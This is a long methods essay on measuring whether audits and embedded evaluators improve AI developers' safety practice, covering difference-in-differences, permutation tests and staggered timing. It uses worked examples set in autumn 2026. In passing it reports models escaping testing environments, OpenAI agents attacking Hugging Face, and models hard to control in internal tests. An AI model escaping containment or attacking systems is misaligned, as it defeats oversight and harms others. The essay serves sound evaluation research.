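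Eight developers are still too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the state should also draw lots within each company. An audit can't examine everything in equal depth. Suppose it covers four subjects: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI agents, and theft of the model itself. For each developer, the state draws two subjects for detailed examination, and the auditors check the other two only briefly. That gives 32 combinations of developer and subject, 16 of which get the detailed examination. If practice varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is

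√(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35

compared with 0.58 for a comparison of six developers with six others. The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect would fall from about 1.2 to 0.7. Three years of fresh draws would bring it down to about 0.4, although that figure is optimistic because one year's audit may still affect the next year's conduct.

Comparing subjects within a company cancels out company-wide changes, but the comparison is misleading if the developer moves staff between subjects. The same is true when a funding cut affects only one subject. Auditors could check for such moves by recording how many people work on each subject before and after the draw.

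Regulators can choose whom to inspect by lottery and still take risk into account. An OSHA programme inspects the most hazardous workplaces, typically those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large randomised trial that Levine, Johnson and Toffel ran within that programme. A state could likewise investigate any AI developer after a serious incident and use the lottery only for routine audits. Researchers should keep a developer investigated after an incident in the group the lottery assigned it to, because dropping it would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed.

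## Estimating an effect with about a dozen developers

A researcher with a usable change in scrutiny and a way to measure safety practice must still separate the effect of scrutiny from ordinary variation in developers' behavior. This is hard with only about a dozen developers, as an invented example shows.

A new evaluator has enough staff to assess three of twelve developers and chooses them by lot. Each developer makes one major release in the year before the draw and one in the year after. The outcome is the percentage of promised safety items, such as test results, that the developer publishes by release day. This reflects timely disclosure more than testing.

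| Invented scores | New evaluator? | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40 | 61 | +21 |
| B | Yes | 55 | 69 | +14 |
| C | Yes | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| D | No | 41 | 65 | +24 |
| E | No | 60 | 79 | +19 |
| F | No | 35 | 49 | +14 |
| G | No | 52 | 61 | +9 |
| H | No | 66 | 72 | +6 |
| I | No | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| J | No | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| K | No | 48 | 44 | −4 |
| L | No | 43 | 35 | −8 |

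The treated developers' average rose from 50 to 64, and the others' from 48 to 55. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is therefore 14 − 7 = 7 points.

### The same estimate as a regression

Researchers usually get this number from a regression, because it can also handle more periods and more information about each developer:

scoreᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + τDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

- aᵢ is the developer effect. It absorbs anything about developer i that stays the same throughout, such as a tradition of openness.
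- bₜ is the period effect. It absorbs anything that moves every developer's score equally, such as better testing tools.
- Dᵢₜ is 1 if developer i has the new evaluator in period t, and 0 otherwise.
- τ is the effect of the evaluator, which the researcher wants to estimate.
- eᵢₜ is the error, meaning everything else that moved this developer's score in this period.

Here the period effect adds seven points between the two years, which happens to equal the estimate of τ. Developer B gained the 14 points that these two terms predict, while A gained seven more and C gained seven fewer. Those differences are the error, and the researcher has to judge whether errors this large could have produced the whole estimate.

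### Why the usual standard error is too small

The estimate is the true effect plus the average error of the treated developers, minus the average error of the comparison developers. Conley and Taber point out in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* that adding comparison groups shrinks only the second average towards zero. The errors of the three treated developers remain in the estimate however many comparison developers the researcher adds.

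Suppose developers' changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what the table shows within each group. The standard error is then

√(10²/3 + 10²/9) ≈ 6.7

With a thousand comparison developers it would still be 5.8.

Statistical software often reports a smaller figure. The usual formula, which allows for correlation between a developer's scores over time, estimates the treated developers' variability from those developers alone. It measures how far A, B and C are from their own average, and three numbers are always closer to their own average than to the true one. In this example it gives about 4.7 instead of 6.7, before the small corrections that some software applies.

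With one treated developer, the formula fails completely. Suppose A is the only treated developer and the study leaves out B and C. The estimate is 21 − 7 = 14 points. The regression fits A's change perfectly, so the formula treats A as having no random variation and gives a standard error of 3.3. By that measure, the estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. That would normally count as overwhelming evidence, but D improved by 24 points without any new evaluator.

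Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated how often this leads to a false discovery. They used 100 comparison units and no real effect, so a test at the 5% level should have found an effect 5% of the time. The actual rate was 84% with one treated unit, 22% with three and 15% with five. The simulated data were well behaved, so the rates could be higher with real data.

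Collecting data on more individuals doesn't solve the problem if few groups are treated. Conley and Taber studied a scholarship scheme that Georgia started in 1993, using data on 34,902 young people in 42 states. They estimated that it raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points under the usual formula. When they instead used fluctuations in the other states to judge how much Georgia's attendance might have changed by chance, the interval widened to between −1 and 21 points.

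### A permutation test

With twelve developers, the researcher can apply the same idea by listing every result that the lottery could have produced. This is a permutation test:

1. Assume the evaluator had no effect on any developer. Each developer's change would then have been the same whichever three the lottery had picked.
2. List all the ways to choose three developers from twelve. There are 220.
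3. For each, calculate the estimate as if those three had been the treated developers.
4. Count how many of these estimates are at least as large as the real one.

Choosing A, D and E gives the largest estimate, 16.8 points. Thirty-six of the 220 choices, including the real one, give seven points or more, so the one-sided p-value is 36 ÷ 220, or 0.16. If the evaluator had no effect, the lottery would still produce an estimate of at least seven points about one time in six. Also counting falls of seven points or more gives a two-sided p-value of 0.32.

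The number of possible ways to choose the treated developers also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the three treated developers had improved more than all the others, the one-sided p-value would be 1/220, or about 0.005. With one treated developer among twelve, it can't go below 1/12, or about 0.08, so even a 50-point improvement would miss the conventional 5% threshold. Alvarez and colleagues advise using at least 20 comparison units for a test at that level with one treated unit.

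Zhu has used this kind of test on AI developers' safety frameworks. When a developer described its revision in prose, 70% of the important changes went unmentioned on the strict measure, compared with 61% when it published an itemised list. The comparison covered 392 changes but only eight revisions, three with prose accounts and five with lists. There are 56 ways to assign those labels to the revisions, and the p-value was 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

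A lottery justifies the permutation test because every set of three developers is equally likely to be drawn. Most natural experiments have no lottery, so the researcher has to assume that chance variation in scores is as large for treated developers as for comparison developers. This is doubtful if the treated developers are small. If a company promises only five items, its score moves by 20 points whenever it publishes one more, so the test would find effects at such companies too often.

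Some tests avoid this assumption by using only the treated units' results. They check how the average effect would change if some individual effects had the opposite sign. But according to Alvarez and colleagues, these tests need at least six treated units to reach the 5% level. With three, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25.

Even a fair lottery can pick an unusual group. Suppose four of the twelve developers release their models openly, and the lottery picks two of them. If open developers were already improving faster, the researcher could count only the possible draws that include exactly two open developers. That leaves 48 draws, so the smallest possible p-value rises to about 0.02.

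### What the study could have detected

A p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the evaluator had no effect. If errors are roughly normal and equally variable in both groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 22 points, so the evaluator might have reduced disclosure somewhat or improved it greatly.

The researcher could have predicted this before collecting any data. To stand out from chance, an estimate would have to be about 13 points, or twice its standard error. But if the true effect were exactly 13 points, the study would miss it about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To detect an effect in 80% of studies, the usual standard in planning, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

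2.8 × 6.7 ≈ 19 points

| Treated developers | Comparison developers | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.4 | 29 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.7 | 19 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.5 | 7 |

Having the evaluator take on three more of the twelve developers would help about as much as adding 91 comparison developers. To reliably detect an effect of seven points, the study would need 64 developers, half of them with the new evaluator. The effects in finance were 10% to 14% of a standard deviation, which would be little more than one point on this scale.

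If the true effect is seven points, a study of three treated and nine comparison developers would find a significant result only about one time in six. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least about twice the true effect. If journals mostly published significant results, readers would greatly overestimate what evaluators achieve.

The assumed standard deviation of 10 points may also be too low. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, by amounts ranging from two points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. The standard deviation of those changes is about 14 points, which would raise the smallest detectable effect from 19 points to 27. The index's new indicators probably account for some of the spread, so a study with fixed definitions should be able to detect smaller effects.

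### More observations from the same developers

Counting model releases instead of developers is tempting because a developer may make several in a year. But those releases share the same managers, safety team and publishing habits. If 60% of the variance in developers' changes comes from things that all of a year's releases share, averaging four releases a year instead of one reduces only the other 40%:

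variance = 60 + 40/4 = 70

The standard deviation falls from 10 to 8.4, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 19 to about 16 points. Even an unlimited number of releases would lower the smallest detectable effect only to about 14 points. A researcher who treated all the releases as independent would claim far more precision than the data support. The developer also chooses how many releases to make, and the evaluator's arrival might affect that choice.

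Using more years of scores can average out some of the error that one year's releases share. If each year's errors were independent, four years of scores before the evaluator arrived and four after would halve the standard deviation to 5 points, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 9 points. But errors often persist from one year to the next. A new head of safety may change a developer's habits for years, in which case four annual scores contain much less information than four independent ones.

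A long history can also help when there is only one treated developer. The researcher measures the gap between that developer and the comparison group in every quarter, then checks whether the gap after the evaluator arrived was unusual. With 19 earlier quarters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. But this assumes that without the evaluator the gap would have kept fluctuating as before, a strong assumption in such a fast-changing industry. Also, no developer has had a safety framework for as long as 19 quarters. Zhu found at least two labelled versions of the framework at only seven of the twelve developers, with two each at OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

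### Synthetic controls and wider samples

The average of nine other developers may be a poor guide to what A would have done without the evaluator. A synthetic control replaces that average with a weighted blend of comparison developers. The researcher chooses the weights so that the blend closely matches A before the evaluator arrived. The gap between A and the blend after that date is the estimated effect. Researchers have used this method to estimate the economic impact of German reunification, for which no single country was an obvious comparison.

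The blend is only as reliable as the history behind it. In the invented data, A scored 40 in the only earlier year. Two very different blends match that score exactly:

| Blend | Before | After | A's score after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third E, two-thirds I | 40 | 48.3 | 61 | +12.7 |
| Ten parts D, one part I | 40 | 62.1 | 61 | −1.1 |

With nine weights to choose and only a few earlier scores, a blend can match A's past almost perfectly by luck and then predict its future badly. Because the gaps before the event were so small, an ordinary gap afterwards looks like an effect. A longer history would help rule out such blends. Alvarez and colleagues describe a test that reduces the problem by choosing the weights from all the periods, including those after the event, on the assumption that there was no effect. Some developers can't have a good synthetic control at all.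 For example, no average of the other companies in the transparency index could match IBM's score of 95.

Including more companies is the most direct way to enlarge the sample. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for their 2025 index, although they scored only 13. With all 23, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 13 points if six gained an evaluator, but only to about 17 if the number stayed at three.

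A wider sample also changes what is being estimated. Wan and colleagues scored Midjourney, which makes image generators, and an evaluator's effect there may be a poor guide to its effect on a company whose agents can break into computer systems. It may be better to include smaller developers of general-purpose models and also analyse them separately.

### Using evidence from other industries

Bayesian methods combine the new data with a prior, which is a statement of how large the effect is likely to be, based on earlier evidence. The auditing experiment in Gujarat found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly two points on this scale. Suppose the researcher expects an effect of two points, with a standard deviation of four because an AI evaluator may be much more or less effective than a pollution auditor. The combined estimate weights each source by one over its variance:

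(2/4² + 7/6.7²) ÷ (1/4² + 1/6.7²) ≈ 3.3 points

The data get only about a quarter of the weight because they are less precise than the prior. The probability that the evaluator improved disclosure rises from 69% before the study to 83% after it. This is more useful to a policymaker than "not statistically significant", and later studies can build on it.

The prior is also the method's main weakness. If the researcher were less confident in the Gujarat comparison and used a standard deviation of 10 instead of 4, the same data would give a combined estimate of 5.5 points. Researchers should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results and show how much the estimate changes under other reasonable priors. The published evidence may also exaggerate the effect if studies that found none were less likely to be published.

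### When evaluators arrive at different times

So far, all three developers have gained their evaluator on the same date. If the dates are staggered, the standard regression can mislead even with no random error. Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* that this regression averages every possible comparison between two groups, including comparisons with developers that already have an evaluator.

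In this second invented example, each evaluator raises a developer's score by 4 points in its first year and 16 in its second. Nothing else changes.

| Invented scores | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (evaluator from year 2) | 50 | 54 | 66 |
| Late (evaluator from year 3) | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Never (no evaluator) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The true effects are 4, 16 and 4, an average of eight. The standard regression combines four comparisons:

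| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early with Never, all years | 10 | 1/3 |
| Late with Never, all years | 4 | 1/3 |
| Early with Late, years 1 and 2 | 4 | 1/6 |
| Late with Early, years 2 and 3 | −8 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is four, half the true figure. Most of the error comes from the last comparison. Late gained four points in year 3, but Early gained 12 because its evaluator was becoming more effective. The regression treats Early's gain as one Late would have made anyway and subtracts it. Without Never in the data, only the last two comparisons remain, with equal weight, and the estimate is −2, which implies that evaluators do harm even though every one of them helped.

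*How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* (Baker, Larcker and Wang, 2022) produced the same reversal in simulations based on real company accounts. It found that 407 of the 744 difference-in-differences papers in leading finance and accounting journals from 2000 to 2019 had staggered dates. It also re-examined two published papers with better methods, and the new estimates often failed to support the original claims.

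The problem disappears if everyone starts on the same date, or if the effect is the same for every developer and never changes. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that constant effects over time are often implausible. They would be especially implausible here, because evaluators need time to learn how a developer works.

The usual fix is to compare newly treated developers only with those that don't yet have an evaluator. In year 2, the researcher compares Early with Late and Never, which gives an effect of 4 points. In year 3, comparing Early and Late with Never gives 16 points for Early and 4 for Late. These three estimates average 8 points, which is the correct answer. The several versions of this fix differ mainly in which untreated developers they use.

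The repair removes the bias, but there are still few developers. In year 3 the estimate depends entirely on Never, so any unusual event at that company would distort it. Some of the newer methods also produce false positives too often when few units are treated. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts Conley and Taber's approach to staggered dates. An evaluator that wants its effect to be measurable could avoid most of these difficulties by starting at all of its developers on the same day.

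## Testing whether the shock changed only scrutiny

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove bias. If developers improved for some reason other than scrutiny, a study of a thousand of them would give a precise but wrong estimate. This can happen in several ways, most of which leave traces in the data.

### Scrutiny that arrives at a low point

Safety practice varies from year to year, partly by luck. A key employee may leave, or two launches may fall in the same month. After an unusually bad year, a developer will usually do better the next, even if nobody intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

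Suppose developers average 60 on a practice scale, and half of any gap from the average normally lasts into the next year. Then

expected score next year = 60 + 0.5 × (score this year − 60)

A developer that scored 40 this year can expect to score 50 next year, while one that scored 60 can expect to stay at 60. If reporters start following the first developer because of its bad year, and the second serves as the comparison, difference-in-differences gives an effect of (50 − 40) − (60 − 60) = 10 points, even though the reporters changed nothing.

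This bias makes scrutiny look more effective than it is whenever trouble attracts it, as it does with most press investigations and regulators' inquiries. The bias goes the other way if a developer invites evaluators in after its best year. A sudden dip or peak in the data just before scrutiny arrives is a sign of the bias. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that workers' earnings tended to dip shortly before they entered a training programme, which made the training look more effective than it was.

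A true coverage shock avoids this bias. Without one, the researcher can average several earlier years to get a baseline, or find comparison developers that had an equally bad year but drew no extra attention. The comparison developers also need long-run averages similar to the treated developer's. If the treated developer normally scores 60 and its match normally scores 40, only the treated developer's score will rise after a year in which both score 40.

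CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments in the summer of 2026. Because that summer was a low point for much of the industry, if developers report fewer such incidents over the following year, that alone will be weak evidence that new scrutiny worked.

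### Responses that come early

Developers often know about new scrutiny before it begins. They negotiate evaluators' access, follow bills through the legislature and get reporters' questions before a story appears. If they tighten their procedures early, the estimate will be too small. Anticipation can also make the estimate too large. If a developer rushes out a poorly tested model in December because an audit law takes effect in January, its "before" score is unusually low, and a return to its normal score looks like an improvement.

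If developers respond early, their behavior changes between the first announcement and the start of the scrutiny. The researcher can exclude that interval and compare behavior before the announcement with behavior after the scrutiny began.

The first announcement can be hard to date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that the essay appeared on a Saturday, which was 12 September. That was 33 days before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Even 12 September may be too late, because Anthropic had said in August that it planned an independent review by METR.

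### The crowded autumn of 2026

Sometimes another event changes safety practice at about the same time as the shock. The estimate will be too high if that event makes treated developers more careful, and too low if it makes them hurry. This threat is the hardest to see in the data, because the result looks like a response to scrutiny. Comparing treated developers with untreated ones removes the bias only if the other event affects both groups equally.

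Anyone who tries to estimate the effect of METR's access to Anthropic will face this problem many times over.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Developers directly involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promises the same | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 18 September | Anthropic names Accenture as an evaluator | Anthropic |
| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
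| 30 September | The FTC confirms its investigation | Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR's access has begun | Anthropic |
| 5 November | METR reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four embedded assessors, and California sues it | OpenAI |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | Anthropic |
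| 24 November | Axios reports employees' fears about unreleased models | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 30 November | Amodei discloses a pause on general releases | Anthropic |

Amodei disclosed several delays on 30 November, and some news reports treated them as one. According to the passage CyberScoop quotes, Anthropic had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful use. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a further delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to the first stage of training for the company's latest model. The six-week delay in the headlines therefore seems to be the one to training. Neither article gives a start date for the pause on releases.

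### Why no single event explains the pause

Without a start date for the pause, a researcher can't be sure which events came before it. For example, the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) may have come too late to matter, because it includes a comment from an Anthropic spokesperson about delays to the training of a recent model. If Amodei described the same delay six days later, the published story can't have caused it, although questions from Axios before publication might have contributed.

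Many of the earlier events could plausibly have made Anthropic more cautious. METR had been working inside the company for at least six weeks and had just published a worrying report. The company had signed the accord, and the FTC was investigating it. The state lawsuits were against OpenAI, but Anthropic may have wanted to avoid being sued next. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on the day Anthropic's shares started trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Anthropic also had new shareholders to consider, and they seem to have liked the announcement, since the share price rose 15.9% the day it was made.

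The models were also changing. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down and inviting evaluators: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Either could have led Anthropic to pause releases even if no evaluator had arrived. In November, the company said it paused because its classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, which supports this explanation.

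Alarming models could also have caused both the Axios story and the pause. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may also have pressed their managers to stop. The story and the pause would then have come close together even if the managers had ignored the press.

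Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay. This is relevant evidence, but companies have an obvious reason to present such decisions as voluntary.

OpenAI is a poor comparison because it also came under more scrutiny, and it told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists neither Microsoft nor Naver as a signatory. Both have safety frameworks and could serve as comparison developers, but neither is much like Anthropic.

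One option is to treat the whole autumn as a single shock and estimate the combined effect of everything that changed. That estimate would not separate METR's influence from the accord's, and it would still include the effect of more capable models.

Another approach is to look for outcomes that one event should affect more than the others. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, with an emphasis on harm to children. METR's November report was about AI research inside Anthropic. If the lawsuits mattered, OpenAI's protections for children should improve most, whereas METR's work should have more effect on how Anthropic monitors its own agents. The separation is imperfect, though, because the lawsuits also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's has a separate count about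 OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

More frequent measurements would also help. To separate the effect of the accord from that of METR's access, a researcher needs observations from the 16 days between them, and few developers release major models often enough to provide these. Daily internal records, such as the share of agents' actions that staff review, would be frequent enough, but embedded evaluators may be the only outsiders who could collect them.

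### Events that bring more than scrutiny

Some events change safety practice directly as well as through scrutiny, which violates the exclusion restriction. For example, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord promised robust internal controls and a board committee as well as an outside auditor. Crediting scrutiny with any improvement due to the controls would overstate its effect. The estimate can also be too low, because engineers who spend weeks preparing documents for evaluators have less time to test models.

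Choosing an event from a quieter period would not solve this problem, because the event itself changes something besides scrutiny. Losing an analyst, for example, can make it more expensive for a company to raise money in any year. A change in behavior at developers that the event reached but whose scrutiny stayed the same would be a sign of this problem. If half of the signatories have an auditor at work six months after an accord like this one, and the rest are still looking for one, a change among the rest would be such a sign.

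| Invented figures | Change in practice score |
|---|---|
| Signed, auditor at work | +9 |
| Signed, no auditor yet | +5 |
| Did not sign | +2 |

Comparing signatories that had an auditor with developers that didn't sign gives an effect of seven points. But signatories without an auditor also gained three points more than the non-signatories, presumably because of the new controls, which leaves four points for the auditors themselves. This calculation assumes that the companies that found an auditor quickly weren't already improving faster, and that the others hadn't started preparing for an audit.

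### When rivals improve too

Scrutiny of one developer can change how its rivals behave. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access, and Altman then promised them the same kind of access at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests one way such spillovers happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. As an Anthropic executive, Amodei has an interest in believing this, but the effect resembles one in workplace safety, where publicity about one employer's fine improved compliance at nearby employers.

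Spillovers like these make difference-in-differences estimates too small. Suppose a new evaluator raises practice scores by 10 points at the developers it watches. Close rivals, which compete for the same researchers, respond by improving by six points, while more distant developers improve by one. Better testing tools also add three points at every developer.

| Invented figures | Better tools | Effect of the evaluator | Total change |
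|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developers | +3 | +10 | +13 |
| Close rivals | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Distant developers | +3 | +1 | +4 |

estimate using close rivals = 13 − 9 = 4

estimate using distant developers = 13 − 4 = 9

Using close rivals as the comparison group hides more than half of the effect here, although the most similar companies are usually the natural choice. Using distant developers gives nearly the right answer. Comparing the two groups also gives a spillover estimate of 9 − 4 = 5 points, close to the true figure of six. In real data, a spillover would appear as improvement among comparison developers soon after the treated ones improve, with the closest competitors improving most.

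Distant developers, however, are more likely to have been on a different trend anyway, so a researcher should report both estimates. If the evaluator hired its staff from the comparison developers, those developers' practice might get worse, which would make the estimate too large.

Anthropic and OpenAI show how a spillover could completely hide an effect. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would start with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If the outcome is whether a developer has embedded evaluators, both companies had moved from no to yes by that date. The difference between them is therefore zero, even though Anthropic's pledge may have brought about both programmes.

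We can't be sure that it did. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked its programme to the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The promise also followed the Hugging Face incident, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to seek outside assessors. California's lawsuit is a less likely cause because it came on the same day as OpenAI's announcement (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), and OpenAI must have negotiated with the four organisations before then.

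### Trends before the shock

The usual check is whether the gap between treated and comparison developers was already changing before the shock. A clear trend is a serious warning that something other than the shock may explain later changes. Anthropic's practice, for example, was probably already changing before November. Nolan reports that in recent months the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

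Finding no significant trend is much less informative, especially with so few developers. In the earlier example with three treated and nine comparison developers, the standard error of a one-year change was 6.7 points. Suppose the treated developers had been gaining on the others by seven points a year all along, which would account for the entire seven-point estimate. A test on one earlier year would detect that trend only about 18% of the time. For a trend of four points a year, the figure is about 9%, not much higher than the chance of finding a significant trend when there is none.

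Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, found the same weakness in published work. For 12 papers in leading economics journals, he calculated how large a trend the usual test would often miss. Such trends could produce a bias about as large as the papers' estimated effects.

Roth also showed that keeping only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. Suppose the treated developers were already gaining on the others before the shock. Their earlier scores will look parallel only if chance has hidden the gain, for instance because the treated developers had bad luck in the last year before the shock. Regression to the mean then adds to the existing trend after the shock, which increases the bias.

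A better approach is to ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a method for this. In one version, the researcher assumes that the departure from parallel trends after the shock was at most M times the largest one seen beforehand. If the gap between the groups never moved by more than three points in an earlier year, then

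possible effect = 7 ± 3M

With M = 1, the effect is between 4 and 10 points. With M = 2, it is between 1 and 13, and the range includes zero once M reaches 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. The researcher can report that figure and let readers judge whether a departure of that size is plausible. Another version assumes that any existing difference in trends continues, but allows its slope to change by a limited amount.

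These ranges do not account for chance. The 95% confidence interval for the seven-point estimate already ran from about −8 to 22, and allowing for M = 1 would widen it to at least −11 to 25. Choosing M also requires judgment about the period. M = 1 assumes that the disturbances after the shock were no worse than those before it. That assumption is hard to defend for autumn 2026, because no earlier quarter had included a White House accord, a series of state lawsuits and the largest stock market debut on record.

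### Placebos and doses

In a placebo test, the researcher looks for an effect where there should be none, for example by using a false start date. If METR's access seems to improve Anthropic's practice even when the researcher pretends that the access began a year earlier, the method is probably measuring something other than the effect of access. Researchers have few earlier dates to try, because the first safety frameworks date only from 2023.

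Placebo dates also show why the pause is such weak evidence about any one event. The pause was disclosed after 29 September, 15 October and 5 November, so the disclosure would fall in the "after" period whichever of those dates a researcher chose as its start.

Another kind of placebo test uses an outcome that scrutiny shouldn't affect but a suspected rival explanation would. If Anthropic improved because its share sale brought in $81 billion, it might also have spent more on customer support, which METR doesn't examine. If customer support improved as much as the practices METR does examine, that would suggest money was the cause. But if customer support scores vary so much that the test could miss a large rise, finding no rise does little to rule out money as the cause.

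Dose checks test whether developers with a larger change in scrutiny responded more. By late November, Anthropic had evaluators with employee-like access, while OpenAI's assessors had less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The other signatories of the accord had promised an outside auditor, and the remaining developers had made no such promise.

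If evaluators improve practice, the gains should follow the same order, with the largest at Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, the other signatories, and then the rest. Chance alone would put the four groups in that order one time in 24. But the developers chose how much access to give evaluators, so the same pattern would appear if the most cautious companies gave the most access and were improving fastest anyway. The order also doesn't account for lawsuits, which increased scrutiny of OpenAI more than of Anthropic. This kind of comparison is more convincing when someone other than the developers determines the amount of scrutiny, as when a newspaper closure removes half of one developer's coverage and a tenth of another's.

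### One event, many studies

A good natural experiment attracts other researchers, who use the same event to study new outcomes. Each study may be sound by itself. But if an event has no effect on anything and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The false finding is also the one most likely to be published. Readers who see only that paper won't know about the 19 tests that found nothing.

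Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, used simulations based on real data to examine the problem of searching the same event for many effects. They then reassessed two events that finance researchers had used many times: a set of US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and an SEC experiment that relaxed limits on short selling for a group of shares. They concluded that many of the published results may be false positives. The SEC had chosen its shares at random, but random selection does not prevent false positives when enough researchers search the same experiment for effects.

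Reusing a shock can also undermine studies that were sound when they appeared. Once one paper shows that losing an analyst reduces a firm's investment, it is harder to argue in another that the same loss affects pollution only through weaker monitoring.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes anyone has tested. With 20 outcomes, an estimate has to be about three standard errors from zero, instead of two, to be significant. This is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are related, and Heath and colleagues recommend methods that account for this.

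The simple correction would soon make a significant result impossible in studies of AI developers. With three treated developers among twelve, the smallest possible one-sided p-value in a permutation test is 1/220, or about 0.0045. Once researchers have tested twelve outcomes, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, so the result would not be significant even if the three treated developers improved more than all the others. METR's arrival at Anthropic could easily attract twelve studies, on subjects from release delays to staff turnover.

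Preregistration would help with part of this. Before seeing the results, researchers publish which event they will study, when they think it started, which developers they will compare and which outcome matters most. Otherwise, five possible starting dates, four comparison groups and three outcomes would let them choose among 60 analyses, about three of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance if scrutiny had no effect. A public register would also let later researchers count the outcomes others had already tried, including those that showed no effect.

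Preregistration can't separate the effects of events that happened together, and it offers little protection when researchers already know the result, as they do for the November pause. But Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, so researchers could still register a prediction about whether it will. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, which leaves time to register a full study of them and measure developers' practices beforehand.

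## Telling a change in practice from a change in appearance

A study with a clean shock, a good comparison group and a precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing, because a developer can improve the score that outsiders watch without becoming safer. It might move staff away from work that nobody checks, or take care only while evaluators are present. It can also hide a decline by publishing less or discouraging employees from talking to outsiders. Studies of other industries give good evidence that scrutiny shifts effort and produces temporary good behaviour, but the evidence that it makes AI developers secretive or silences their staff is still anecdotal.

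### Effort that moves to the watched task

Displacement happens when improvement where a company is watched leads to decline where it is not. Companies that lost a financial analyst manipulated their accounts more, which suggests that analysts deter manipulation. But managers can also make a year's profits look better through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or overproducing so that each unit seems cheaper to make. Outsiders find these decisions harder to challenge, because a cut in research might be good management.

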